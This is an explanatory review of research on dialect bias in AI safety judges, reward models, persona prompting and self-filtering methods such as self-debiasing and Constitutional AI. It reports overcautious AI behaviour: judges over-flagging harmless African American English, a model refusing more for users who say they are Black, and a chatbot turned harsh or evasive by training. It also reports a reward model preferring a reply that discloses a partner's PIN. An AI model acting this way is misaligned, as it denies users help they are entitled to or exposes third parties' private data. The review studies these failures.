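The penalty persists in at least one classifier that people still use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a free model trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard English. The AAE tweets averaged 0.28 for toxicity and 0.046 for "identity hate", compared with 0.15 and 0.005 for the standard English tweets. At every cut-off between the extremes, the classifier flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets. Ghimire didn't pair tweets with the same content and assumed they were all harmless, so an unknown part of the gap may reflect real differences in content. He also didn't test the model's recommended successor.

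In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small language models score the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups, including 11 varieties of English. The models averaged 96% on dialectal consistency, defined as 100% minus the average gap in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects. Their agreement with human labels was only 49%, so Faisal and colleagues concluded that disagreement with people was a bigger problem than inconsistency across dialects.

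But consistent accuracy doesn't rule out a dialect penalty. Suppose a judge rates the same 100 harmless and 100 toxic statements in standard English and in dialect. In standard English it flags 10 of the harmless statements and 70 of the toxic ones, so 160 of its verdicts are correct. In dialect it flags 25 and 85, and again 160 are correct. Its consistency is 100%, although it flags two and a half times as many harmless statements in dialect. The prompt also included a note that the statements were in various dialects and an instruction to rate how much dialect affected the judge's own verdicts, which an ordinary filter's prompt wouldn't include.

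Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the paired design in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They used 2,019 AAE tweets and standard English versions written by crowdworkers, and had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. These included rudeness and aggression, which are close enough to toxicity to suggest how newer models might judge it. The models rated AAE tweets as less polite and more aggressive than standard English tweets with the same intent.

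The gap generally grew when a model saw both versions side by side, though not in every Llama model tested. A filter that scores one text at a time would avoid this increase, but a developer who has a model choose the less offensive of two drafts would not.

Naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap even larger, whereas telling human raters the dialect in a 2019 experiment made them more lenient. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because the human raters were also told how to use the information and rated offensiveness instead of traits. Even so, a developer can't assume that adding "this text is in AAE" to a judge's prompt will help.

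Kondapally and colleagues trained models further to give each AAE tweet the score they had already given its standard English version, which requires no new human labels. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement didn't hold consistently when the models compared tweets side by side.

### Prejudice without any mention of race

A developer might test a model's attitudes by asking it about Black people. Hofmann and colleagues showed why this can miss a dialect penalty. Their method, matched guise probing, adapts an older experiment in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They put a tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability of each of a list of adjectives as the next word. For paired tweets, the association between an adjective and AAE is

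q(x) = average of log [ P(x | AAE version) / P(x | standard version) ]

A positive value means the model links adjective x more strongly with AAE. If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after the AAE version and 0.001 after the standard one, that pair contributes 0.69. The same calculation would work for a judge, with x as the answer "Yes" to "Is this text offensive?"

The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models most strongly linked with African American English (AAE) included "lazy", "stupid", "rude" and "aggressive". When the prompt named African Americans instead of using the dialect, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". In made-up trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

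Hofmann and colleagues also checked whether the models responded negatively to any unusual text. Appalachian English and text with random errors didn't produce the same pattern to the same degree, and individual features of AAE, such as "finna" or a missing "is", each triggered the stereotypes. The study measured judgments of speakers, though, and a model that rates a speaker as aggressive won't necessarily rate the sentence as toxic.

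Training on human feedback seemed to improve only the models' overt descriptions of African Americans. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For speakers of African American English, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

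A better-controlled experiment by Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), *Aligning to What?*, points the same way. They trained the base models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on preference data meant to make models helpful and harmless. The overall pattern of associations with dialect barely changed, whichever of three training methods they used on Llama, while associations with named racial groups shifted more easily. Translating the preference data into AAE changed the associations only slightly. Before this training, Llama 3 linked AAE with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, a less negative pattern than Hofmann and colleagues found. The prejudice may therefore take different forms in different models.

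Stated identity and dialect can have opposite effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests included a statement of identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others were written in African American English or Singapore English, or in standard English with no identity given. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. Qwen never refused.

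Haq and Saldías's counts for AAE don't support their description of dialect as a "jailbreak" that switches off the model's caution. Gemma evaded the task 630 times after a stated Black identity, 116 times after a request in AAE and 95 times after a request in plain standard English. Leaving out the statement of identity seems to explain the drop from 630. Only Singapore English, with 16 evasions, had fewer than the plain request. About 98% of all the refusals were mild, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt", and a single invented sentence represented AAE. The experiment does show that one stated word, "Black" instead of "White", can change how a model behaves when a dialect cue doesn't. A developer who tests a judge only by naming the author's race would therefore learn little about how it treats AAE.

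### Reward models

Developers who train a chatbot on people's preferences often use a *reward model*, which learns those preferences and scores the chatbot's replies. If the reward model penalises African American English (AAE), the chatbot can learn to avoid the dialect before any filter checks its output.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. The researchers converted the prompts and replies into African American English using rules for grammar and spelling, and assumed that the better reply stayed better. Every model became less accurate at picking the better reply, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

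Some of the mistakes concerned safety. When someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model preferred a refusal. In AAE, it preferred a reply that gave the PIN. Another model preferred a sympathetic answer to a question about having a sick dog put down, but preferred a flat refusal when the reply was in AAE. AAE speakers could therefore get worse protection as well as worse help.

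All 17 models also scored standard English replies higher than the AAE versions, by a large margin of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations of the within-pair differences. However, this result depended on machine-made text. On 2,365 pairs from tweets and other real language, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts are an imperfect check because they had no prompts and looked little like chatbot replies, but they still make it unsafe to conclude that reward models penalise AAE as people write it.

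### Getting the pairs right

Dialect text generated by rules is a likely reason for the conflict. AAE-speaking students rated the spelling rules that Mire and colleagues used at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. A model may mark down text made with these rules because it reads oddly, and a speaker of AAE might do the same. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic AAE makes dialect effects look too small, whereas in the reward-model experiment it made them look larger. The direction of the error is hard to predict, so real speech is the safer starting point.

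Even then, someone has to write the standard English version, and it may lose some of the original's force. The 2026 paper offers a way to limit this problem. Its researchers had a Gemini model translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English and then back into AAE, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. They calculated

consistency = share of tweets with label(AAE) = label(standard), among those with label(AAE) = label(AAE translated back)

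They also left out back-translations that the speakers found unnatural. If a model gives the two AAE versions the same label but the standard version a different one, dialect is the more likely cause. A translation that weakens a tweet could still go undetected if the back-translation happens to get the same label as the original.

The study applied this method to sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) from six models. Before the correction, the label differed between dialects for 15% to 53% of tweets, depending on the model. After it, the range was 13% to 48%, so changes in translation explained little of the inconsistency. These figures are not rates of false toxicity flags, but the method would apply directly to a toxicity judge.

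Reclaimed slurs raise a different problem, because no translation into standard English can keep both the word and its meaning. Replacing the slur with "bro" may preserve the meaning, but it removes the word the judge reacts to. Leaving the slur in can turn a friendly greeting into an insult, depending on who seems to be speaking. A developer can test grammar on pairs without slurs or swearing, and test reclaimed words separately.

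HateCheck, a public set of test cases from 2021, takes the second approach. It includes hateful uses of a slur and harmless ones, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Sabadin and colleagues report that the four systems its creators tested got only 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses right, though they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. In their own tests, which didn't cover AAE, two current guard models were still worse than native speakers at telling harmful uses from harmless ones in most of 11 languages.

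Finally, samples of tweets in two dialects may differ in topic. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that some topics were both more common in African American English (AAE) tweets and more likely to be labelled "abusive". Pairs of texts that say the same thing in each dialect remove this difference, so they are the right way to test whether dialect causes a penalty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that this also removes a real difference, because speakers of different dialects often talk about different things. To estimate how many posts a community would lose to a filter, a developer needs that community's ordinary, unpaired posts, with speakers of the dialect deciding which are harmless.

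### When the model seldom writes in the dialect

Almost all of this evidence concerns text that people wrote, or machine translations of it. A model may seldom encounter African American English (AAE) when it judges its own text, because it seldom writes any. If 20 of a model's 10,000 replies are in AAE and it wrongly flags 15% of them, it makes three mistakes. The developer wouldn't notice, but a novelist who wants dialogue in AAE would run into such mistakes repeatedly.

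The 2026 paper on rewriting shows how the dialect can disappear earlier. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of its six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the collection, all six gave standard English continuations a higher probability, even after an AAE opening. AAE's less regular spelling could explain part of this, since it makes any particular version harder to predict. Results were more mixed when the models had to choose between two continuations. After AAE, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% on a separate test sample.

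Reward models could strengthen this tendency. Mire and colleagues tested 17, and all of them scored a standard English reply to an AAE prompt higher than an AAE version of the same reply, though the AAE was again machine-generated. So if a log contains little flagged AAE, the model may already have replaced it with standard English. A shortage of AAE replies is not always a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used AAE than when it used standard English. But a filter that sends AAE text back for rewriting can also change a user's own words, which is harder to defend.

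To test self-judgment properly, a developer would have to get the model to write AAE, for example by asking for dialogue or having it continue real posts. The developer could then pair each text with a standard English version and have the same model judge both. But model-written AAE can be a caricature. Three native speakers compared continuations of 200 AAE openings and flagged 35.2% of the ordinary ones as exaggerated. The share fell to 5.1% when the researchers used activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity, to favour AAE. A judge may be right to flag a caricature, so AAE speakers need to rate each text before the developer counts a flag as a mistake.

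## Asking the model to judge as a member of a group

Instruction-tuned judges tend to match White raters slightly better than Black raters by default. *Sociodemographic prompting* tries to change whose ratings a judge matches by telling it to rate text as a person of a stated gender, race, age or education would. It is cheap, because a developer adds a line to the prompt instead of recruiting people. A prompt modelled on those of Occhipinti and colleagues might read:

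> You are a Black woman aged 35 to 39. You come across this comment on Reddit: [comment]. How offensive do you find it? Choose from (A), not offensive at all, to (E), very offensive.

The default judge gets the same question without the first sentence, so any change in its rating comes from the profile.

The profile should move the judge's average rating by as much as the group's average differs from the average of all raters. If Black raters' average is 0.05 higher than everyone's on a scale from 0 to 1, a Black profile should raise the judge's average by about 0.05. If women rate like everyone else, a woman's profile should change nothing. This is a minimum requirement, because a profile that added 0.05 to every comment's rating would meet it without reflecting which comments the group objects to.

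The Reddit comment about men who tell women what to do with their bodies shows how a profile can fail. The men and the women who rated it both gave it an average of 0.375, while the default judge averaged 0.62. With a man's profile, the judge averaged 0.36, almost the same as the men. With a woman's profile, it averaged 0.05 and gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Its similarity score *s* for the women still rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because two of them had chosen that answer. A judge can move closer to a group on *s* even when its average rating is far from the group's.

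### Profiles that worsen the match

Occhipinti and colleagues ran this test on 12 instruction-tuned models and 11 base models. The table shows their results for rating how offensive Reddit comments are. The first column of figures shows how much the group's real ratings differ from the average of all raters, and the other two show how far the profile moved the models' ratings.

| Profile | Real difference | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
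|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.011 |
| Black man | +0.061 | +0.063 | −0.011 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |

In the instruction-tuned models, the Black profile raised ratings about 50% more than it should have. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, but the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

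These models also matched several groups less well with a profile than without one. On offensiveness, *s* fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.087 for Black women and 0.035 for women when the judge had the matching profile. The drop for Black raters is equivalent to moving about 30% of the judge's probability one point further from their answers. Politeness ratings showed no such drop for minority groups, and on the intimacy of tweets only the Black profile clearly lowered *s*, by 0.018.

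This does not show in the average over all groups and tasks, where profiles helped five of the instruction-tuned models, hurt five and left two unchanged. Larger models were no better at using a profile. The wording was not the cause either, since a second version, in which the model stated its own race or gender in a mock interview, had worse results for every group.

When Occhipinti and colleagues combined the results from the three tasks, base models improved for every group. The gain remained when they looked only at each model's most likely answer, so it didn't come just from changing how evenly the models spread their probabilities. But base models started out too strict on offensiveness, and most profiles made them more lenient, so part of their improvement is a general correction that has little to do with the group in the prompt.

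### How much of the harm comes from stereotypes

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers a stereotype in instruction-tuned models that the named group takes offence more easily. But any profile might change the ratings, whoever it describes. Comparing two profiles helps separate these explanations, because an effect common to both cancels out.

The instruction-tuned models' ratings were 0.106 higher with a Black profile than with a White one, while the real difference between the groups was 0.070. They were 0.043 higher with a woman's profile than with a man's, when the real difference was about zero. These exaggerated differences support the stereotype explanation. In the base models' ratings, the difference between Black and White raters was 0.075, almost exactly right, and the difference between women and men was 0.018. The real differences are uncertain because the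 dataset has only a few dozen Black raters.

The drop in similarity is weaker evidence of a stereotype. The Black man's profile moved ratings by 0.063, almost exactly the real difference of 0.061, but the models still matched Black men's ratings less well, probably because these judges were already too strict. Suppose all raters average 0.30, Black men average 0.36 and the default judge averages 0.40. A profile that correctly adds 0.06 moves the judge from 0.04 above Black men's average to 0.10 above it.

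The results across profiles fit this account. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more the match worsened (a correlation of −0.93), even among models given the same profile. A developer should therefore correct a judge's overall strictness before adding a profile. Otherwise, a faithful profile may seem to worsen the match, and an unfaithful one may seem to improve it.

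### Predicting individuals, groups and everyone

Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in October 2026. They prompted nine models, from small Llama models to Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict whether a particular rater would call a text offensive. The texts came from three datasets of offensive or unsafe text: D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN. In one condition, the model was given only the text. In another, it was also given the rater's full demographic profile. In a third, it first had to reason about whether the rater's group would read the text differently from other people.

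They then averaged the predictions for each group and for all raters, and compared these averages with the real ones. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| What the model predicted | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's answer, balanced accuracy | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| A group's majority answer, balanced accuracy | 63.0% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
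| All raters' majority answer, balanced accuracy | 67.3% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Share of a group answering "offensive", squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Share of all raters answering "offensive", squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Profiles barely helped to predict individuals' judgements, which makes sense, since demographics explain only a few per cent of the disagreement about a text. They helped more with averages, where personal differences largely cancel out. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier work underestimated the value of profiles because it tested them on individuals.

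Profiles could also produce the large drop in squared error without helping the model predict what each rater would say. Without a profile, the model gets an identical prompt for every rater of a text and should give the same answer each time, so its estimate of the share who find the text offensive is 0% or 100%. If the true share is 40%, an estimate of 0% has a squared error of 0.16. Profiles vary the prompt and therefore the answers. If 30% of the answers become "yes", the error falls to 0.01, even if the model assigns those answers to the wrong raters.

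Wang and colleagues' own data suggest that this matters. They also asked the models directly what share of a broad group of people would find a text offensive. Without any profile, the squared error of that estimate was 0.065, half the error from averaging profile-based answers. Averaging the estimates made with different raters' profiles reduced the error further, to about 0.050. Profiles helped partly because models without them overestimated agreement. For 37% of texts, these models predicted that fewer than 10% of people would object, but this was true of only 17% of texts. With profiles and reasoning, the models made that prediction for 26% of texts.

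Reasoning more clearly improved the models' predictions of how a rater's group would differ. Given only a profile, the models nearly always predicted no difference. When they had to reason about the group, their predictions matched the groups' overall tendencies more closely. For one D3CODE text on a historically sensitive subject, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would object even though most people didn't. But when a group's reaction to a text departed from its usual tendency, the models predicted the direction less than four percentage points better than chance. The main results also average over groups, so profiles could improve predictions overall and still make them worse for Black raters.

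### Asking what percentage of a group would object

A developer can also ask the model to estimate a group's view without playing a member of it. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the answers with how people in each group had themselves rated the same 120 comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people rated each comment.

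For women, one estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Models also did better than individual human estimators, who tended to underestimate how many people would object.

The comparison makes sense once the error has been split into parts. For an average of k answers, Amin and colleagues write the expected squared error as

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

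where μ is the bias that all the answers share, V is how much single answers vary, and γ is how strongly their errors are correlated. People chosen at random from the group and rating for themselves have no shared bias or correlation, so their error is just V/k. But V is large because each person can say only yes or no. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, V is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the average of four women has an expected squared error of 0.06. A model does equally well on that comment if its estimate is typically off by about 24 percentage points.

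Matching a few raters is therefore a low but relevant standard. POPQUORN has about one Black rater per comment, and a model's rough estimate of what most Black raters would say could be more accurate than that one person's answer. Adding more raters keeps improving the human average, but rerunning the same model helps little because it gives nearly the same answer, and its bias remains.

Models were generally less reliable for smaller groups. On the chatbot conversations in DICES, all 16 models made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Some of this increase may be noise, since the narrower groups had so few raters. But several models estimated the views of Gen Z men without a college education better than those of Gen Z as a whole.

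An accurate percentage also doesn't prove that the model knows anything about the group, because the model could estimate how toxic a comment seems to people in general and give the same figure for every group. Amin and colleagues tested for this by subtracting a model's estimate for one group from its estimate for another and correlating the result with the real difference between the groups. For women and men, the best model scored 0.34 and people estimating their own group's view scored 0.27, which was not a significant difference. For men and non-binary people, the human correlation was 0.31, while DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B with reasoning and GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort all scored below 0.08. Only GPT-5.1 at lower reasoning effort did about as well as people.

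Reasoning sometimes made the estimated percentages less accurate, contrary to Wang and colleagues' finding. For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that a comment including "MEN ARE TRASH" didn't target non-binary people, and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning models often stopped estimating what people would say and applied a definition of toxicity themselves.

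### Why the studies disagree

The three experiments asked models for different things and compared the results with different standards.

| | Occhipinti and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Amin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task for the model | Rate the text as a member of the group | Predict whether a described rater would object | Estimate the percentage of the group that would object |
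| Measure | Match with the group's spread of ratings | Match with individual answers and with averages | Distance from the group's percentage |
| Compared with | The same judge without a profile | The same judge without a profile | Human ratings and estimates |

An average is easier to predict than a full spread of ratings. A model can correctly predict that 60% of a group will object without predicting how many people would be mildly offended and how many very offended. The comparisons also measure different things, because a profile can make a judge worse at representing Black raters while its estimate remains better than one person's answer. Occhipinti and colleagues found the harm by looking at each group separately, and an average over groups can hide it.

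The prompt probably matters as well. A model told that it is a Black woman may exaggerate, while asking it for percentages makes clear that the group's members disagree. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues in which models described a group's opinions more accurately than they acted them out. Different prompts could also explain the conflicting results on reasoning. Wang and colleagues told their models to consider how opinions would divide among a broad group of people, and never to infer an opinion from an identity alone. Amin and colleagues switched on the models' built-in reasoning without such guidance.

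None of the three studies compared role-play with percentage estimates on the same models, texts and groups, so these explanations remain untested. That comparison would take little work on DICES, which has enough raters to show whether asking for percentages also avoids the harm to Black raters.

### Longer profiles and combinations of prompts

Adding more detail to a profile doesn't reliably improve agreement with human ratings. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available characteristics on five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Agreement usually peaked with one to three characteristics. For toxicity, Mistral's agreement (κ) rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and politics. The profile with all eight characteristics was never the best. For offensiveness, only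 race improved agreement, and only in two models.

The peak arises partly because the researchers reported the best combination of each size. Eight characteristics make 28 possible pairs but only one full set, and the best of 28 would usually beat a single attempt even if every combination were equally good. Still, the full profile was significantly worse than the best combination for most models, so developers have little reason to use it.

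In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) combined four prompts instead. One was the default, one named the group, and one was a version that another model had revised to improve its accuracy. The fourth gave a "value profile", a summary of the group's values that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from 14 of the group's labelled examples. They tested the prompts for eight groups defined by race and gender, using a dataset of social media posts.

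The last three prompts usually beat the default, but none worked well for Hispanic women. Naming a group made the models answer "not offensive" more often, and Hispanic women had called more of their posts offensive (65%) than any other group. As with the overly strict judges, shifting the answers in the same direction for every group helped some groups and hurt others.

A small classifier that combined the four answers did best overall. Four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible patterns, so the classifier in effect learned what the group's raters usually said for each pattern. It needed labels from every group, so it is closer to a correction based on human ratings than to a way to avoid collecting them.

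### Past ratings and stated values

Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Orlikowski and colleagues and by Sorensen and colleagues, in which demographics predicted a rater's judgments less well than the rater's past ratings or values did. Predicting from ratings or values suits a personal filter, because its user can rate some examples or describe what they object to. But this method can't represent a group that has supplied no ratings. This is also the main weakness of per-rater models, which can only learn from the people in the dataset.

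### Correcting the model with a small human sample

A developer often wants a group's average over a whole collection, such as how offensive people over 50 would find a model's replies. The developer can have the model rate everything, have people from the group rate a random sample, and use the sample to correct the model:

corrected average = model's average on all texts + average of (human rating − model rating) on the sample

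Suppose a model's ratings of 1,000 comments average 2.9 on a five-point scale. If people rate a sample of those comments an average of 1.2 points lower than the model does, the corrected average is 1.7. This correction can work even if the model is badly biased, because the sample shows how large the bias is.

In March 2026, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić tested a more elaborate version of this method in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*. They took 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, had GPT-5.2 rate the same comments, and let the correction use 200 of the human ratings. Each method produced a range meant to contain the group's true average 95% of the time. The table shows the results for three age groups over 20 repetitions.

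| Method | Ranges containing the true average | Average error, in percentage points | Error for people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without a profile | 11.7% | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with a profile | 13.3% | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with ten rated examples | 53.3% | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Correction with a random sample | 95.0% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Correction with a targeted sample | 95.0% | 6.0 | 5.2 |

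The uncorrected ranges were narrow because the model had rated every comment, but they were centred on the wrong values. A profile hardly changed this. Across eight models, it sometimes made the ratings much less accurate, and Claude Haiku 4.5's average error rose from 28.9 to 48.4 points. Ten rated examples cut that model's error to 5.3 points, even though the ratings came from raters in general and not from the group in question. This is more evidence that much of the apparent failure to take a group's perspective is poor use of the rating scale.

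The targeted sample included more human ratings where a second program predicted GPT-5.2 would make its largest errors. This slightly improved the estimate for people over 50 but worsened the average over the three age groups, so a random sample is the better default. Targeting also didn't guarantee more ratings from small groups. Black raters supplied an average of 6.8 of the 200 ratings, compared with 9.0 in the random sample. A developer who cares about a particular group should set a minimum number of ratings from that group.

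These tests were easier than real use in one way, because the "true" average was calculated from 1,000 ratings that included the 200 used for the correction. Mehrotra and colleagues also didn't report how close the average of those 200 human ratings alone came to the true average. If the model's ratings correlate only weakly with the group's, the corrected estimate may be little better than that simple average.

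### Choosing a method and recruiting new raters

Asking an instruction-tuned model to judge as a member of a group is the riskiest choice of profile. It may be worth trying if the developer already has ratings from that group and can check that the profile brings the model's ratings closer to them. Without the group's ratings, nobody can tell whether the profile has moved the model's judgements towards the group's views or towards a stereotype of them.

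Asking for a percentage is the better way to quickly estimate how a large group would react to a text. The estimate can help find texts that need human attention, or supplement a dataset that has one or two raters per group. Past ratings or stated values are more useful for a single user. A corrected estimate is the safest choice for a group's average over many texts, and it suits a model's own output especially well. When people rate a random sample of that output, their ratings will reveal any leniency the judge shows towards text it wrote, along with any other bias.

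The correction fixes the average without changing individual verdicts, so a developer can learn from it that a filter is too strict by a group's standards, but not which texts to restore. A reliable answer about one disputed text requires many more people. Estimating the percentage of a group that considers the text harmful to within about 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 100 raters from that group.

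New raters are needed when the group is small or narrowly defined, when the question is how its view differs from another group's, or when no recent ratings exist to check the model against. They are also needed when the text uses a dialect or a reclaimed word that the model may not understand. Amin and colleagues add that in high-stakes decisions, the people affected may have a claim to take part themselves, even if a model could predict what they would say.

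## Using self-judgments as a safety filter

A small sample of human judgments can show that a filter is too strict for some group on average, but the filter still acts on one text at a time, often using the model's own judgment. *Self-supervised safety filtering* means removing, rewriting or down-weighting text based on the model's judgments, without new human labels. This saves money on labeling, but it also applies the model's learned definition of harm wherever a developer uses the filter.

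| Where the verdict acts | What happens | How far a mistake reaches |
|---|---|---|
| A finished reply | The system discards the reply and tries again or refuses | One user |
| The choice of the next word | The model lowers the probability of words it associates with harm | Every reply written with the method switched on |
| Critique and revision | The model criticises its reply and rewrites it | One user, or the next model if developers train on the rewrites |
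| Reward in training | The model's preferences between replies become a training target | Everything the trained model writes |
| Training data | The developer drops texts that score badly | Every model trained on what is left |

Discarding finished replies is the easiest use of self-judgments to audit, because a log can keep both the reply and the model's judgment of it. Schick and colleagues point out that the model has to write a whole text before it can reject it, which is wasteful, and that discarding doesn't help if the model produces objectionable text every time.

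### Steering the choice of words

Their alternative, self-debiasing, applies the model's judgment while it is still writing. At each step the model predicts the next word twice. One prediction follows the text so far, x. The other follows x′, which is the same text after an opening line such as "The following text contains a threat". Words that become more likely after this line are the ones the model associates with threats. The method measures the change for each word w, then adjusts the original probabilities:

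Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x′)

new p(w | x) ∝ α(w) · p(w | x)

Here α(w) is 1 if Δ(w) is zero or positive, and e^(λΔ(w)) if it is negative. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The developer chooses λ, and a larger λ penalises the suspect words more.

In this example, a model has written "My neighbour is a" and has only three words to choose from next. The opening line is a notice of rude language, and λ is 10.

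| Next word | p after x | p after x′ | Δ | α | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| saint | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 1 | 0.70 |
| gardener | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 1 | 0.28 |
| jerk | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Simply asking for text that is not rude can fail, because language models in 2021 often misunderstood negation and because a text that someone introduces as "not racist" probably has something to do with racism.

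Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on GPT-2 XL with 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Averaged across its six attributes, such as toxicity and threats, Perspective API flagged 39.4% of the ordinary continuations. Self-debiasing lowered this to 28.8% at λ = 10 and 17.6% at λ = 100. For 100 of the prompts, three US crowdworkers also rated each continuation. They found toxicity in 39.0% of the ordinary continuations and 19.7% of the debiased ones, while Perspective API flagged toxicity in 69.0% and 31.0%. Toxicity roughly halved by both measures, but Perspective API flagged far more of it than the crowdworkers did.

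The same arithmetic can suppress a dialect even when the text insults nobody. In an invented example, a model would continue a sentence with "gonna" 60% of the time and with "finna", an African American English (AAE) word for "about to", 40% of the time. If the line about rude language shifts both to 50%, Δ for "finna" is −0.1. Its probability then falls from 40% to about 20% at λ = 10, and to below 1% at λ = 100, even with the lower limit of 0.01 that Schick and colleagues set for α. Schick and colleagues tested toxicity and stereotypes, not dialect. They checked the quality of the model's English on Wikipedia articles, where a loss of AAE wouldn't show.

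In one of Schick and colleagues' results, an average improvement hides a loss in one category. They gave three other models pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and counted how often each model preferred the stereotyped one. A neutral model would score 50%. Self-debiasing moved all three models closer to 50% overall, but further away on pairs about sexual orientation, where one model went from 67.9% to 77.4%. They suggest that both sentences in such pairs can be discriminatory, in which case the method penalises both. For example, one sentence may say that nobody can trust gay men and the other may say the same of straight men.

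### Critique, revision and reward

Larger models can explain in words what is wrong with a text. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this ability to train a chatbot at the AI company Anthropic without any human labels for harmlessness. The "constitution" is a short list of written principles. The training runs like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to draw out something harmful.
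2. The model criticises its answer in light of a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, then rewrites the answer. This happens four times.
3. The developers train a base model on the rewrites.
4. The new model writes two replies to each request, and a feedback model picks the less harmful one according to a principle.
5. The developers train a preference model on these choices, and use its scores as the reward in further training.

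When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. It then wrote in its critique that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and rewrote its answer to advise against the idea.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, and people made 135,296 of helpfulness. Crowdworkers who tested the finished chatbot found it less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both. This is a strong result for the method, but people still set the standard at several points. Researchers wrote the principles and most of the evidence that a model could do the judging, a set of 438 comparisons in which they had decided which reply was better. They also told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which probably lowered the harmlessness score of the model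 trained on human labels for both.

Bai and colleagues report that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. In the largest models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. A developer therefore can't rely on the critique to explain the change. If the model overstates the rudeness of a harmless line in AAE and rewrites it in standard English, the next model learns in step 3 to write the standard version from the start.

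In step 4, the feedback model was nearly certain of almost every choice when it reasoned before choosing. Training on those probabilities made the chatbot's responses more extreme, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%. Too much training also made the chatbot harsh, or led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile requests. Bai and colleagues reduced these problems by rewriting principles to discourage accusatory replies, which shows how directly the wording of the principles can shape the chatbot's behavior.

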